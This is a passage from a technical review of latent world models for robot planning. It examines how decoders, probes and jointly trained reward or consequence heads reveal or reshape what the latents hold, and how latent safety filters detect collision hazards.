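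Without a control, it is hard to tell whether an error in a decoded image comes from the decoder or the world model. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), a decoder on a frozen model draws predicted scenes with irrelevant blocks missing or in the wrong place. The researchers believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced blocks. Their linear probes support the idea that the model drops irrelevant objects, but a misplaced block could equally come from a wrong prediction by the model.

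The simplest control is to decode latents of real frames that the decoder has not seen. *LePlanner* does this for each of its decoders. The decoder for the two-room task reproduces new frames almost perfectly, so *LePlanner* treats its pictures of plans as evidence about the world model. The decoder for a task with a T-shaped block has an error only 3.7 times lower than that of always showing the average training picture. Its pictures are accurate enough to locate the block, but their blur is not evidence about the world model.

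### Latents that no image produced

A decoder that works on real frames may still be unreliable on predicted ones. *V-JEPA 2* trains its decoder on the encoder's output, then applies it unchanged to the predictor's output. The predictor may produce latents unlike any the encoder produces, and the decoder then has to extrapolate.

A classifier can test whether predicted latents differ from encoded ones. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026), a paper on image generation, trains a small network to tell generated latents from encoded ones. Given one of each, the network correctly identifies which is which about 95% of the time. An engineer could run the same test on a world model's predicted latents. A score near 50% would be reassuring, because it would mean the classifier couldn't tell them from encoded ones.

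Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured how much unfamiliar latents increase a decoder's error. They trained small world models on a chaotic equation. The standard decoder learned only from encoded latents and predictions one step ahead, while a second decoder also learned from long rollouts. They scaled distances so that 1 is the average distance between the latents of unrelated states. At a distance of 0.3 from the true state's latent, the standard decoder had an error of 0.38 and the rollout-trained decoder had 0.28. At 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47.

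The predicted latents were equally far off in both versions, so the gap suggests that the standard decoder handled them worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder, because the extra loss also trained the encoder and the predictor, and the two versions have different latent spaces. Shah and Shrestha also found that the standard version's forecasts became useless sooner as the latent grew from 16 to 48 numbers. One possible explanation is that a rollout in a wider latent can drift away from the decoder's training data in more directions. If that is right, latents of 192 numbers may be worse still, though the evidence comes from one equation.

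The obvious remedy is to fit the decoder to predicted latents as well, which *Mind the Gap* does by pairing each predicted latent with the frame that actually followed. Its decoded images score 0.991 for similarity to the real frame when they come from encoded latents and 0.983 when they come from predicted ones, where 1 means identical.

But this training rewards the decoder for correcting the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor always places the pan two centimetres too far left, the decoder can learn to draw it two centimetres further right. The picture then matches the world, while the planner still acts on the misplaced pan. The decoder can do this only where predicted latents differ from encoded ones, because it draws the same picture whenever it gets the same latent. A high classifier score would mean that they usually differ. So this remedy can raise accuracy while lowering fidelity,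 even though the world model is frozen.

A planner adds a difficulty because it searches for unusual latents. The planner in *Mind the Gap* picks intermediate goals by searching over codes that each stand for a sequence of actions. With codes taken from recorded behaviour, the error was 0.081 for the first predicted goal and 0.216 for the second. With codes chosen by the planner, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The planner had found codes that put the last latent very close to the target, but through an intermediate goal unlike the recorded one.

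These intermediate goals looked diffuse when decoded. The robot's behaviour suggests that the cause was poor goals rather than decoder extrapolation. It succeeded in 73.3% of attempts when aiming at latents of real future frames, compared with 38.7% when using the planner's own goals. Keeping the search close to recorded codes made the decoded pictures sharper and raised success to 48.7%. Testing a decoder only on rollouts of recorded actions would have missed these poor goals.

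Planning can work well even when the decoded pictures are blurry. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, action codes of four numbers gave the best planning with the robot arm, even though larger codes gave sharper pictures. The blurrier pictures still showed the direction of movement and whether the gripper touched the object, which was enough for the planner.

A probe or decoder can also receive latents unlike those it was fitted on because the world model has since changed. A probe trained alongside the world model always lags a little behind it, but engineers can avoid this by fitting a new probe to each saved version. The problem returns when a model keeps learning in use. *AdaJEPA* updates its world model between plans, so a probe or decoder fitted beforehand can go out of date if the updates change the latents.

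### Three errors from one decoder

Many published probe scores come only from latents of real frames, so they do not test the predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this on the cart-pole task by using the true state as the latent and adding noise to the transitions that the planner relied on. The probe's score stayed perfect at every noise level, while the planner's reward fell.

They found a similar gap in trained models. For three kinds of world model, probes on the latents of real frames recovered positions well and velocities less well. When they applied the probes to predicted latents for the cart and pole, the forecasts of models trained on images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The predicted latents were also poor when compared, without a probe, with the latents of the frames that followed.

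Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, turn this comparison into a protocol. (The "fidelity" in the title is closeness to the real next state, so it is a kind of accuracy.) They freeze Maes and colleagues' world model and fit a two-layer decoder $D$ that outputs the physical state, such as the position and angle of a block. The decoder learns only from latents of real frames. They then freeze it too and compute three errors on new episodes:

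$$E_{\text{repr}}=d\big(D(z_{t+1}),\,s_{t+1}\big),\qquad E_{\text{pred}}=d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\,s_{t+1}\big),\qquad E_{\text{excess}}=E_{\text{pred}}-E_{\text{repr}}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the true next state, and the hat again marks the predicted latent. The function $d$ divides the squared error for each part of the state by that part's variance, then averages the results. $E_{\text{repr}}$ doesn't involve the predictor, so it measures the combined error of the encoder and decoder. $E_{\text{excess}}$ is the error the predictor adds. If the prediction were perfect, the two latents would be equal and the excess would be zero, however bad the decoder was.

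Before any further training, the three tasks gave very different results:

| Task | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Share added by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 22% |
| Moving between two rooms | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 99.7% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.3% |

On the cube task, nearly all the error is present before the predictor is involved. Cheung and He conclude that the protocol has little power there, which $E_{\text{pred}}$ alone would not reveal. They also report that the decoded predictions on this task are worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at its present speed, with a skill score of −0.74, where 0 would be a tie. Even a perfect predictor would have scored about −0.73 through this decoder, so their own figures don't support their decision to count the result against the predictor.

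The excess error has a limitation of its own. Let $e=D(z_{t+1})-s_{t+1}$ be the decoder's error on the real latent, and let $\delta=D(\hat z_{t+1})-D(z_{t+1})$ be the change in its output when the predicted latent replaces the real one. Leaving out the scaling by variance,

$$E_{\text{excess}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[e\cdot\delta]$$

The last term can be negative. Suppose the decoder places the pan 1 cm too far right when given the real latent, and the predictor's error shifts the output 1 cm left. The decoded position is then correct and the excess is −1 cm, even though the predicted latent is wrong.

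To check whether their decoder was extrapolating, Cheung and He compared the excess with latent drift, the distance between the predicted latent and the real one. Across 15 saved versions of the model for the block task, average excess and average drift correlated at 0.85. This supports using the decoder to compare versions of a model, though both measures shrink with training, which would produce some correlation anyway.

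For single transitions, the correlation almost vanished on two of the three tasks, at 0.012 on the block task and −0.007 on the cube task, so the decoded error of a step gave almost no indication of how far off the latent was. On the two-room task, where the state has only two numbers, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.59. The cancelling term above may partly explain the weak correlations, as may drift in directions that don't affect the decoder. The 0.85 therefore gives little support to an inspector who wants to check one particular plan.

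### Better readings, same planning

Cheung and He then asked whether better decoded predictions mean better plans. They trained the released models for five more epochs, with three training seeds, and saved a version after every epoch. On the block task, the first epoch cut $E_{\text{pred}}$ by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, $E_{\text{pred}}$ fell by another 11%, but planning success changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Across these 15 saved versions, the correlation between $E_{\text{pred}}$ and planning success was −0.010.

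To test whether the task had become too easy to show an improvement, Cheung and He grouped the trials by how much training data covered the block's starting position. Where data were sparse, success began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and ended at 87.5%, so it stopped improving while there was still room to improve.

The correlation of −0.010 is weak evidence. With 15 points, the true correlation could be about 0.5 in either direction. The 15 versions come from only three training runs, and their error varied by about 15%. However, results from the other tasks also suggest little relationship between error and planning success. In the two-room task, five more epochs cut the error by 93%, while planning success fell by 0.7 points, well within the noise.

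Cheung and He did not test why the link breaks down. They suggest that the one-step error may come mostly from transitions that planning never visits, that the search itself or accumulated rollout errors may limit planning, or that the planner's score may barely respond to the parts of the latent that the extra training improved. The planner never uses the decoded state, so a decoder can describe the next step very well and still reveal little about which plan will win.

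### A head that matched ordinary training

In a second set of runs in the same study, Cheung and He added a consequence head that learned the physical state from the encoder's latents, with a loss weight of 0.1. They discarded the head after training. They had first proposed it as an improvement. On the two-room task, it reduced $E_{\text{pred}}$ by 91.8%, and the reduction held across training seeds.

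The five extra epochs without the head reduced the error by 93.1%. On the block task, the reductions were 42.2% with the head and 39.7% without it, with widely overlapping intervals. The differences in planning success between the two were −1.3 points on the block task, +0.2 on the two-room task and +0.9 on the cube task, and every interval included zero. If Cheung and He had compared the head only with the original model, they would have credited the head with an improvement of more than 90% that came from ordinary training.

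A head could still have a larger effect if it were present from the start of training, or if it predicted a consequence that the encoder had dropped. On the block and two-room tasks, a decoder could already read the state from the latents almost perfectly, so the head had little error to send back to the encoder. On the cube task, the head had far more error to correct, yet $E_{\text{pred}}$ fell by only 1.0%, perhaps because the loss weight and the learning rate were small.

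Cheung and He also evaluated the original models with different planning seeds, which change only the planner's random draws. Success ranged from 84% to 96% on the block task, 82% to 88% on the two-room task and 58% to 84% on the cube task. The 26-point range on the cube task is more than five times the largest effect of any training they tried. With one training seed, the head appeared to change success on that task by +6, −4 and +6 points, depending on the planning seed. Single-run comparisons therefore need caution, including the 12-point drop Zhou and colleagues reported when they let a decoder's error train the predictor.

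## Does joint training improve or damage the world model's own predictions?

Published experiments suggest that joint training can either improve or damage a world model's predictions. Cutting off a decoder's gradient ruined one world model and may have improved another. Reward heads made a large difference in some models and almost none in others.

These results come from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, here the reader's gradient, and measure what changes. Most of these ablations measure how well an agent plays or plans with each model, which is weak evidence of how well the model predicts. Cheung and He, for instance, saw decoded predictions improve while planning success stayed the same.

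### What an improvement can consist of

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the world model, encoder and predictor together. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimise the world model's own training error, and $\theta_{\text{joint}}$ the weights that joint training finds. Then

$$L_{\text{WM}}(\theta^*)\;\le\;L_{\text{WM}}(\theta_{\text{joint}})$$

because nothing is lower than a minimum. So a head can't push the world model's training error below the level it could reach alone. If a head does improve the predictions, then either ordinary training had stopped short of the minimum, or the gain appears only on new data, or the gain is in something that $L_{\text{WM}}$ doesn't measure. The red ball in Zhu and colleagues' game is an example of the last kind, since keeping it in the latent may even raise the prediction error.

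This also makes $L_{\text{WM}}$ a poor measure for comparing models with different latents. Halving every number in the latents cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving any prediction. Loss terms that keep the latents spread out limit this rescaling, but a latent still becomes easier to predict if it leaves out an unpredictable object. A fair comparison needs a measure outside the latent, such as the error in decoded images or physical positions.

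### Decoders that train the world model

The most extensive ablation is in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside its own world model. The world model trains jointly with a decoder that reconstructs the screen, a head that predicts the reward, and a head that predicts whether the game is about to end. The part of the agent that chooses moves learns from the latents but sends no gradient back to them.

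Hafner and colleagues put a stop-gradient between the latent and the decoder and retrained the agent on 55 games. Scores fell on 51 games, rose on 3 and stayed within 5% on the other. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 1, the median score fell from 1.64 to 0.04.

In DreamerV2, only the decoder's gradient forces the latent to keep the contents of the screen. Without it, the latent just had to be predictable and to help predict rewards and episode endings, which are rare in many games. The ablation therefore removed most of the world model's training signal, so it doesn't show that a decoder's gradient helps world models in general.

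Joint training lowered performance in DINO-WM, where the conditions were nearly the opposite. Its frozen encoder already captures the scene in detail, so the predictor has a full target to learn from. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on the decoder's error, success at pushing the T-shaped block fell from 92% to 80%.

They evaluated planning on this task with 50 pairs of start and goal. If the ablation used the same number, the two scores are 46 and 40 successes, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +25 points. Chance could explain the drop, even before allowing for differences between training runs. If the drop is real, it is fairly large compared with the effect of reducing the training data. In another of their experiments, cutting the data from 18,500 recorded trajectories to 10,000 lowered success only from 92% to 88%, and cutting it to 5,000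 lowered success to 72%.

In that data experiment, Zhou and colleagues also scored the predicted images, which got worse along with planning. They report only task success for the decoder ablation, so it is unknown whether the decoder's gradient made the predictions worse. It may have done so because pixel error depends mostly on large areas of the picture, while the planner compares features in which the exact angle of the block may matter more.

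### Reward heads

Hafner and colleagues ran the same test on the reward head. When they stopped its gradient, scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and tied on 18. The median rose from 1.64 to 1.68. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but they warn that a few games with extreme scores dominate the mean. They suggest that latents not tuned to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

However, a game score depends on the world model, the agent trained inside it, and the data that agent collects. An agent that plays better reaches new parts of the game, and its world model then trains on those too.

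Hansen and Wang (2026) avoided these problems in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* by measuring the predictions directly on fixed data. Their world model has 350 million parameters and learned from videos of 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, mazes and Atari games. They first trained a network to turn images into latents and back, then froze it and trained the predictor for 180,000 steps without rewards.

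From that point, Hansen and Wang trained two versions for another 30,000 steps each. One had a reward head that sent its gradient into the predictor, and the other had no reward head. The predictor had no access to the head's internal signals, so the head could change the predictions only through the gradient.

The comparison between the versions with and without the reward head is fair because the encoder and decoder stayed frozen, so both versions predict latents in the same space and use the same decoder. Hansen and Wang measured how much closer the decoded rollouts came to the real video than a forecast that repeats the last frame. The advantage was 3.01 decibels without the reward head and 3.14 with it. An advantage of three decibels means roughly half the squared pixel error of the repeated frame, and the extra 0.13 means the error is about 3% lower with the reward head than without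 it.

They also tested whether the predictions depend on the actions, by feeding the model shuffled actions and dividing the resulting error by the normal error. A ratio near 1 would mean that the actions barely affect the predictions. The ratio was 1.67 without the reward head and 1.62 with it. Hansen and Wang found no significant difference on any of their measures. By comparison, when they trained the predictor for 30,000 steps on data sampled evenly across tasks, the rollout advantage rose by 0.68 decibels over the base model and the action ratio by 0.27.

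This result is the best evidence that a head's gradient can leave predictions essentially intact, but it covers a mild case, because the head was added after long training and couldn't change the encoder. An average over 200 tasks could also hide gains on some and losses on others. Hansen and Wang don't compare how well the two versions plan.

### World models that don't reconstruct images

If image prediction already makes the latent keep the information that determines reward, a reward head's gradient adds little. That gradient should matter more when the world model doesn't predict images. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) provides a test by removing the image loss from DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, and adding a network that predicts the encoder's output for the next image. A stop-gradient on the target and a higher learning rate for the parts that make the prediction keep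 the latents from collapsing.

They trained the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and used a score that gives extra credit for rare achievements:

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Reward head's gradient stopped | 12.7% |
| New latent-prediction loss removed | 3.2% |
| DreamerV3, with image reconstruction (published score) | 14.5% |

The reward gradient added 3.5 points, more than the spread between runs of either version (2.1 and 1.6 points). This fits the expectation, although Crafter and Atari differ too much for a strict comparison with DreamerV2. In both systems, the objective that trains the latent to hold general information matters far more than the reward head. Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7), so it isn't better on every measure.

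Earlier attempts to drop the image loss did worse on Crafter. MuDreamer, which trains its latents by predicting the agent's actions and the value of each state, scored 7.3% in Hauri and Zenke's runs. Yet it had roughly matched Dreamer on Atari and simulated robots, and beaten it when natural video replaced the plain backgrounds. Hauri and Zenke suspect that actions carry too little information about the scene in Crafter. However, a training signal that depends on little of the picture helps when the background is full of irrelevant motion.

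Hauri and Zenke could still display the model's state as pictures, because they trained a decoder on detached latents.

### Loss balance

DreamerV2 gives the image loss and the reward loss equal weight, but the image loss has more influence because it adds up errors over 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss in simulated robot tasks.

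This weakens the evidence from the near-tie in Hafner and colleagues' reward ablation. Stopping an already weak gradient will change little, whether or not a stronger one would have helped. The argument isn't conclusive, because a small loss can still have a large gradient and the ratio may differ on Atari.

Ma and colleagues raised the reward weight from 1 to 10 and 100, and the agents learned much faster. To rule out differences in the data collected, they then trained world models with different reward weights on one fixed set of recordings. A network that estimated the positions of the relevant objects from the latents made smaller errors when the reward weight was higher.

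Ma and colleagues also show how this changed one prediction, in which a robot arm tries to pull up a lever and fails. Each model saw 15 frames and predicted the next 35. The model with a reward weight of 1 had learned that the lever moves when the arm moves, and it predicted both the motion and the rewards incorrectly. The model with a weight of 100 predicted both correctly. Here the head's gradient corrected the forecast itself, which a probe on frozen latents could not have done. They chose this attempt as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often such corrections happen.

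The opposite extreme also failed. With the image loss removed and only the reward left, learning was slower and results varied widely between runs. Ma and colleagues therefore adjust the weights automatically. Each loss $L_i$ gets a learnable scale $\sigma_i$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i}+\log\sigma_i\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i=L_i$, so each weighted loss settles at about 1. A loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, and very large weights can make training unstable. They therefore replace $\log\sigma_i$ with $\log(1+\sigma_i)$, which gives a weight of

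$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i}=\frac{2}{L_i+\sqrt{L_i^2+4L_i}}$$

With this formula, a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 9.5 and a loss of 1,000 gets a weight of 0.001, so the weighted losses are about 0.1 and 1. The smaller loss is now a tenth of the larger, instead of a hundred-thousandth.

With automatic weights, DreamerV2 succeeded in over 75% of attempts at one difficult robot task and over 90% at another, where it had previously learned nothing useful. The gains were marginal on Crafter and on simulated robots with plain backgrounds. Ma and colleagues explain that the relevant objects are prominent in those scenes, so the image loss captures them anyway. The image loss is least likely to capture small objects. Hafner and colleagues suspect that DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball because the ball is a single pixel.

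Ma and colleagues found that, on tasks with randomly changing backgrounds and robot colours, the latent-prediction loss stabilised with automatic weights and diverged without them. The loss may have stabilised only because the latent left out the background, so this result doesn't show that the model predicted the robot's motion any better.

### Heads for physical state

Zhu and colleagues trained their head on the positions and sizes of every object that matters, which is closer to what an inspector would want to read than a narrow label like reward. They also tested two ways of training with the head. In the simpler version, the head reads only the latents of real images, so its gradient reaches only the encoder. In the full version, they also apply the head to predicted latents, holding its weights fixed, and the error trains the predictor as well.

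| Task | No head | Gradient to encoder only | Gradient to encoder and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 66.4% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Red ball with three white balls | 1.1% | 73.6% | 81.2% |

These are planning success rates. Another table in the paper gives 2.7% for the three-ball game without a head and 1.1% for the version with one white ball, so the 1.1% here may be an error, but the conclusion is the same either way.

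The gains on the block and cube tasks are small. Each figure averages five sets of 50 attempts, so the full head added 10 successes out of 250 on the block task and 9 on the cube task. Cheung and He saw larger swings on both tasks when they changed only the planner's random draws. The gain on the three-ball game is far too large to be explained by that kind of noise.

About nine-tenths of that gain came from the encoder's gradient alone. Without the head, the latent barely encodes the red ball, so plans that push it to quite different places look the same to the planner. The encoder's gradient fixes this by changing the latents the planner compares, so success could rise even if the predictor were no better at forecasting motion. The last 7.6 points, from the predictor's gradient, more likely reflect better predictions. Zhu and colleagues write that the head reduces latent prediction error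 but give no figures for it. Success fell from 81.2% with four-step plans to 59.4% with six steps and 29.4% with eight, so long rollouts remained difficult.

Their probes show what the head cost. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, these are the errors of a linear probe for the balls' positions:

| Game | Ball | No head | With head |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white ball | Red | 0.983 | 0.006 |
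| | White | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Three white balls | Red | 0.960 | 0.007 |
| | White | 0.163 | 0.255 |
| Six white balls | Red | 0.833 | 0.005 |
| | White | 0.975 | 0.554 |

With one or three white balls, the red ball's gain came partly from losses on the white balls, even though the head's labels included them. With six, the original latent had kept almost no information about the white balls, and the head improved results for both colours.

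On the block task, the head reduced the linear probe's error for the full state from 0.057 to 0.030. A two-layer probe's error was almost the same in both models, 0.0055 without the head and 0.0058 with it. So the information was already in the latent, and the head mainly rearranged it into a form that a linear probe can use. On the cube task, no probe could recover the cube's rotation with or without the head. The head's labels were upright boxes drawn around the objects, and these boxes contain little information about rotation.

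The way the head's output is compared with the labels can matter as much as the labels. The three white balls look identical, so the head has no basis for predicting which one the labels list first. Zhu and colleagues convert each ball's box into a set of sines and cosines and add these up over the balls, which gives the same total in any order. This method produced the 81.2%. Keeping the balls in an arbitrary fixed order gave 76.8%. Pairing each output with the best-fitting ball, frame by frame, gave 1.7%, hardly better than having no head. Testing only this last method could have suggested that joint training doesn't work.

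### Models shaped almost entirely by heads

Some world models have no objective apart from their heads. The best-known is MuZero, a program from 2019 that plays board games and Atari by searching through predicted latents. It is trained only to predict quantities that matter for play, such as the reward and the value of a position, and not to reproduce the picture. In the joint formula, this means setting $L_{\text{WM}}$ to zero. Its search compares moves using the heads' outputs, so for rewards and values these outputs are faithful to the planner by construction. It is much less clear what else the latents contain.

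In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, Guei and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder jointly with MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, using a loss that keeps predicted latents consistent with encoded ones. The model learned better latents for the board games. Its predictions became less accurate as rollouts grew longer, but the program still played well because its search made up for the errors.

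The difference may arise because almost every stone on a Go board affects who will win, while much of an Atari screen has no effect on the score. However, Guei and colleagues added the extra losses to the training, so the decoded pictures come from a modified MuZero, and the original may keep less of the scene.

Models of this kind depend heavily on labels. TD-MPC2 is a world model for robots that relies on rewards and values instead of images. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on recordings without rewards, it failed every attempt at four planning tasks. Ma and colleagues trained its predecessor, TD-MPC, with rewards, but it learned three robot tasks less efficiently than their balanced version of Dreamer, which also learns from images.

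### Why the results conflict

A single training step shows when a head helps the world model's own objective and when it gets in the way. Let $g$ be the gradient of the world model's error and $h$ the gradient of the head's error, both with respect to the world model's weights. A small joint step of size $\eta$ changes the world model's error by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\|g\|^2+w\,g\cdot h\right)$$

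If $g\cdot h$ is positive, training the head also reduces the world model's error, so the world model learns faster. If it is zero, the head has no immediate effect. If it is negative, the head slows the world model's learning, and a large enough weight makes its predictions worse. For example, with $g=(3,0)$ and $h=(-1,2)$, the world model's error changes by $-\eta(9-3w)$, so the model stops improving at $w=3$ and gets worse above that.

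As the world model approaches its minimum, $g$ shrinks towards zero, and $\|g\|^2$ shrinks faster than $g\cdot h$, so a conflict that was harmless early in training can start to undo what the model has learned. Hansen and Wang added their reward head late, when such damage should be easiest to see, and found almost no damage. This suggests that predicting rewards conflicted little with predicting video in their model.

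The ablations look less contradictory when the table includes what else was training the latent:

| Ablation | Other signals that fill the latent | Gradient off | Gradient on | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues, decoder | Rewards and game endings | 0.04 | 1.64 | Median game score |
| Hafner and colleagues, reward head | Images | 1.68 | 1.64 | Median game score |
| Hauri and Zenke, reward head | Latent prediction | 12.7% | 16.2% | Crafter score |
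| Zhu and colleagues, three balls | Latent prediction | 1.1% | 81.2% | Planning success |
| Zhu and colleagues, T-shaped block | Latent prediction | 91.2% | 95.2% | Planning success |
| Zhou and colleagues, decoder | Pretrained frozen encoder | 92% | 80% | Planning success |
| Hansen and Wang, reward head | Frozen encoder trained on images | 3.01 dB | 3.14 dB | Prediction quality |

Joint training produced large gains where the other signals had left out something the task needs, such as the Atari screen or the red ball. The gradient made little difference where the latent already held that information, as with the T-shaped block in Zhu and colleagues' model and the video in Hansen and Wang's. Harm is most likely when the reader must recover details that the planner doesn't use, as may have happened in DINO-WM, or when the latent has too little room for two objects, as with the red and white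 balls.

The size of these effects depends on the loss weight. In the two-feature example, the head changed nothing when its weight was below the threshold and replaced one feature with the other when it was above. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report opposite results from the same ablation if they used different weights.

Only one row of the table measures the predictions directly. In the other rows, a change in score could come from the predictor, the distances the planner compares, or the data the agent collected. None of the ablations used a label for a rare accident. The closest case is the red ball, an important feature that ordinary training had dropped, but it was visible in the images and the head had plenty of labelled examples.

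## Can joint training reveal a danger that frozen latents have lost?

A latent safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a safer one if a reader of the world model's latents predicts a failure. Engineers have built such filters with both probes and consequence heads, so their experiments help show whether accident labels can make a world model keep information about a danger that it would otherwise lose.

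### How a latent safety filter works

A filter has to act before the accident is visible. Nakamura and colleagues start with a classifier $\ell$ whose output is negative for latents that show a failure. They then train another network to estimate a safety value $V$, which looks ahead through the world model's predictor:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(P_\phi(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The value is negative if the latent already shows a failure, or if every choice of actions eventually leads to one. When the robot proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent and computes its value. If that value is below a small margin, the robot instead takes the action the filter rates safest.

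In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recording, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20%.

The filter can only avoid failures that the latents represent. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that a world model's raw latents often weren't informative enough for their filter, so they trained an extra network on top of them. Such a network can strengthen information that is only weakly present in the latents, but it can't recover information that is missing from them.

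Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train the failure classifier jointly with the world model. Joint training doesn't help if the danger never appears in the recordings. In their example, a simulated car must avoid two areas, and no recording shows it entering one of them. When the world model predicts a drive into that area, the predicted car jumps to a safe place, so even a classifier that reads the prediction correctly will output "safe".

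Nakamura and colleagues used both jointly trained and later-fitted classifiers, but never on the same task.

### A ball, a block and three encoders

Mootz and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their maze with a ball and a movable block. In each episode, they put the block in one of the maze's seven free cells at random. The encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show where the block is. An action is a series of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while it brakes afterwards. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead.

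They used the hazard labels to fit a probe to the frozen latent, to train a second copy of the world model jointly with a consequence head at a loss weight of one, and to train a separate encoder that sits beside the unchanged world model.

Mootz and colleagues then trained the same kind of small classifier on each of the three latents, so the comparison measures what joint training put into the latent, not how well the head had learned to decode it.

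Even the best classifier can't tell a safe action from a hazard if both have the same latent. Continuous latents never match exactly between recordings, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each pair of a cluster and a bin is a cell, and the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose there are only two cells, one with 90 safe actions and one hazard, and the other with 10 safe actions and no hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can stop the hazard only by refusing every action in the first cell, including 90 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.90.

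The general proof has the same form. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell with $b_j\ge 1$, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

This is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches the bound, so no filter that makes one decision per cell can do better.

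The classifiers that Mootz and colleagues deployed can make different decisions within a cell. To compare them fairly, the researchers used conformal calibration to give every filter the same limit on missed hazards. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes, sorted each classifier's danger scores for these hazards, and set its filter's threshold at the 11th smallest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in this order, so the filter accepts it with a probability of at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee, but its filter refuses more safe actions.

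To test whether each latent keeps information about the block, they also made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| Measure | Frozen latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
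| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

For practical purposes, the frozen latent had lost the information about the block. Its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter still met the overall limit on missed hazards, because the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict many collisions with the walls. But it accepted hazards caused by the block more than eight times as often as hazards in general. A single error rate over all hazards can therefore hide the filter's failure to detect a hazard that the latent doesn't represent.

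Joint training recovered a little information about the block. On the frozen latent, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was 0.0012% of the distance between unrelated hazard scenes. On the jointly trained latent it was 1.1%, about 900 times as large, and on the separate encoder's latent it was 88%. The head's gradient evidently made the world model respond to the block, but in nine pairs out of ten the response was too weak for the classifier to use. This is consistent with the theorem by Yu and colleagues, which guarantees at best that two latents differ, not that they are far apart.

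The last row of the table comes from running the planner in 109 episodes with a reachable goal. The planner reached 72% of the goals without a filter, but many episodes ended in a collision. The filters on the frozen and jointly trained latents prevented most collisions by stopping the ball so often that it usually never reached the goal. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter. The gap between 0.39 and 0.32 is about eight episodes, too few to show that joint training made the results worse.

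In this test, the planner always used the original world model, even when the filter read the jointly trained latent. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether the changes joint training made to the world model interfere with planning.

### What else could explain the gap

The gap between the separate encoder and the other two designs is large, but they differ in more than how the gradient flows. The separate encoder is a convolutional network, while the world model's encoder is a transformer with a latent almost ten times as large. The separate encoder also learned to predict a graded quantity, the brake time, as well as the yes-or-no label. Mootz and colleagues trained the separate encoder three times but each world model only once, in one environment and with one loss weight.

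Testing only one loss weight is the most important limitation on the conclusion about joint training, because a head may change nothing until its weight passes a threshold. A weight of 10 or 100 might have made the world model keep the block in its latents.

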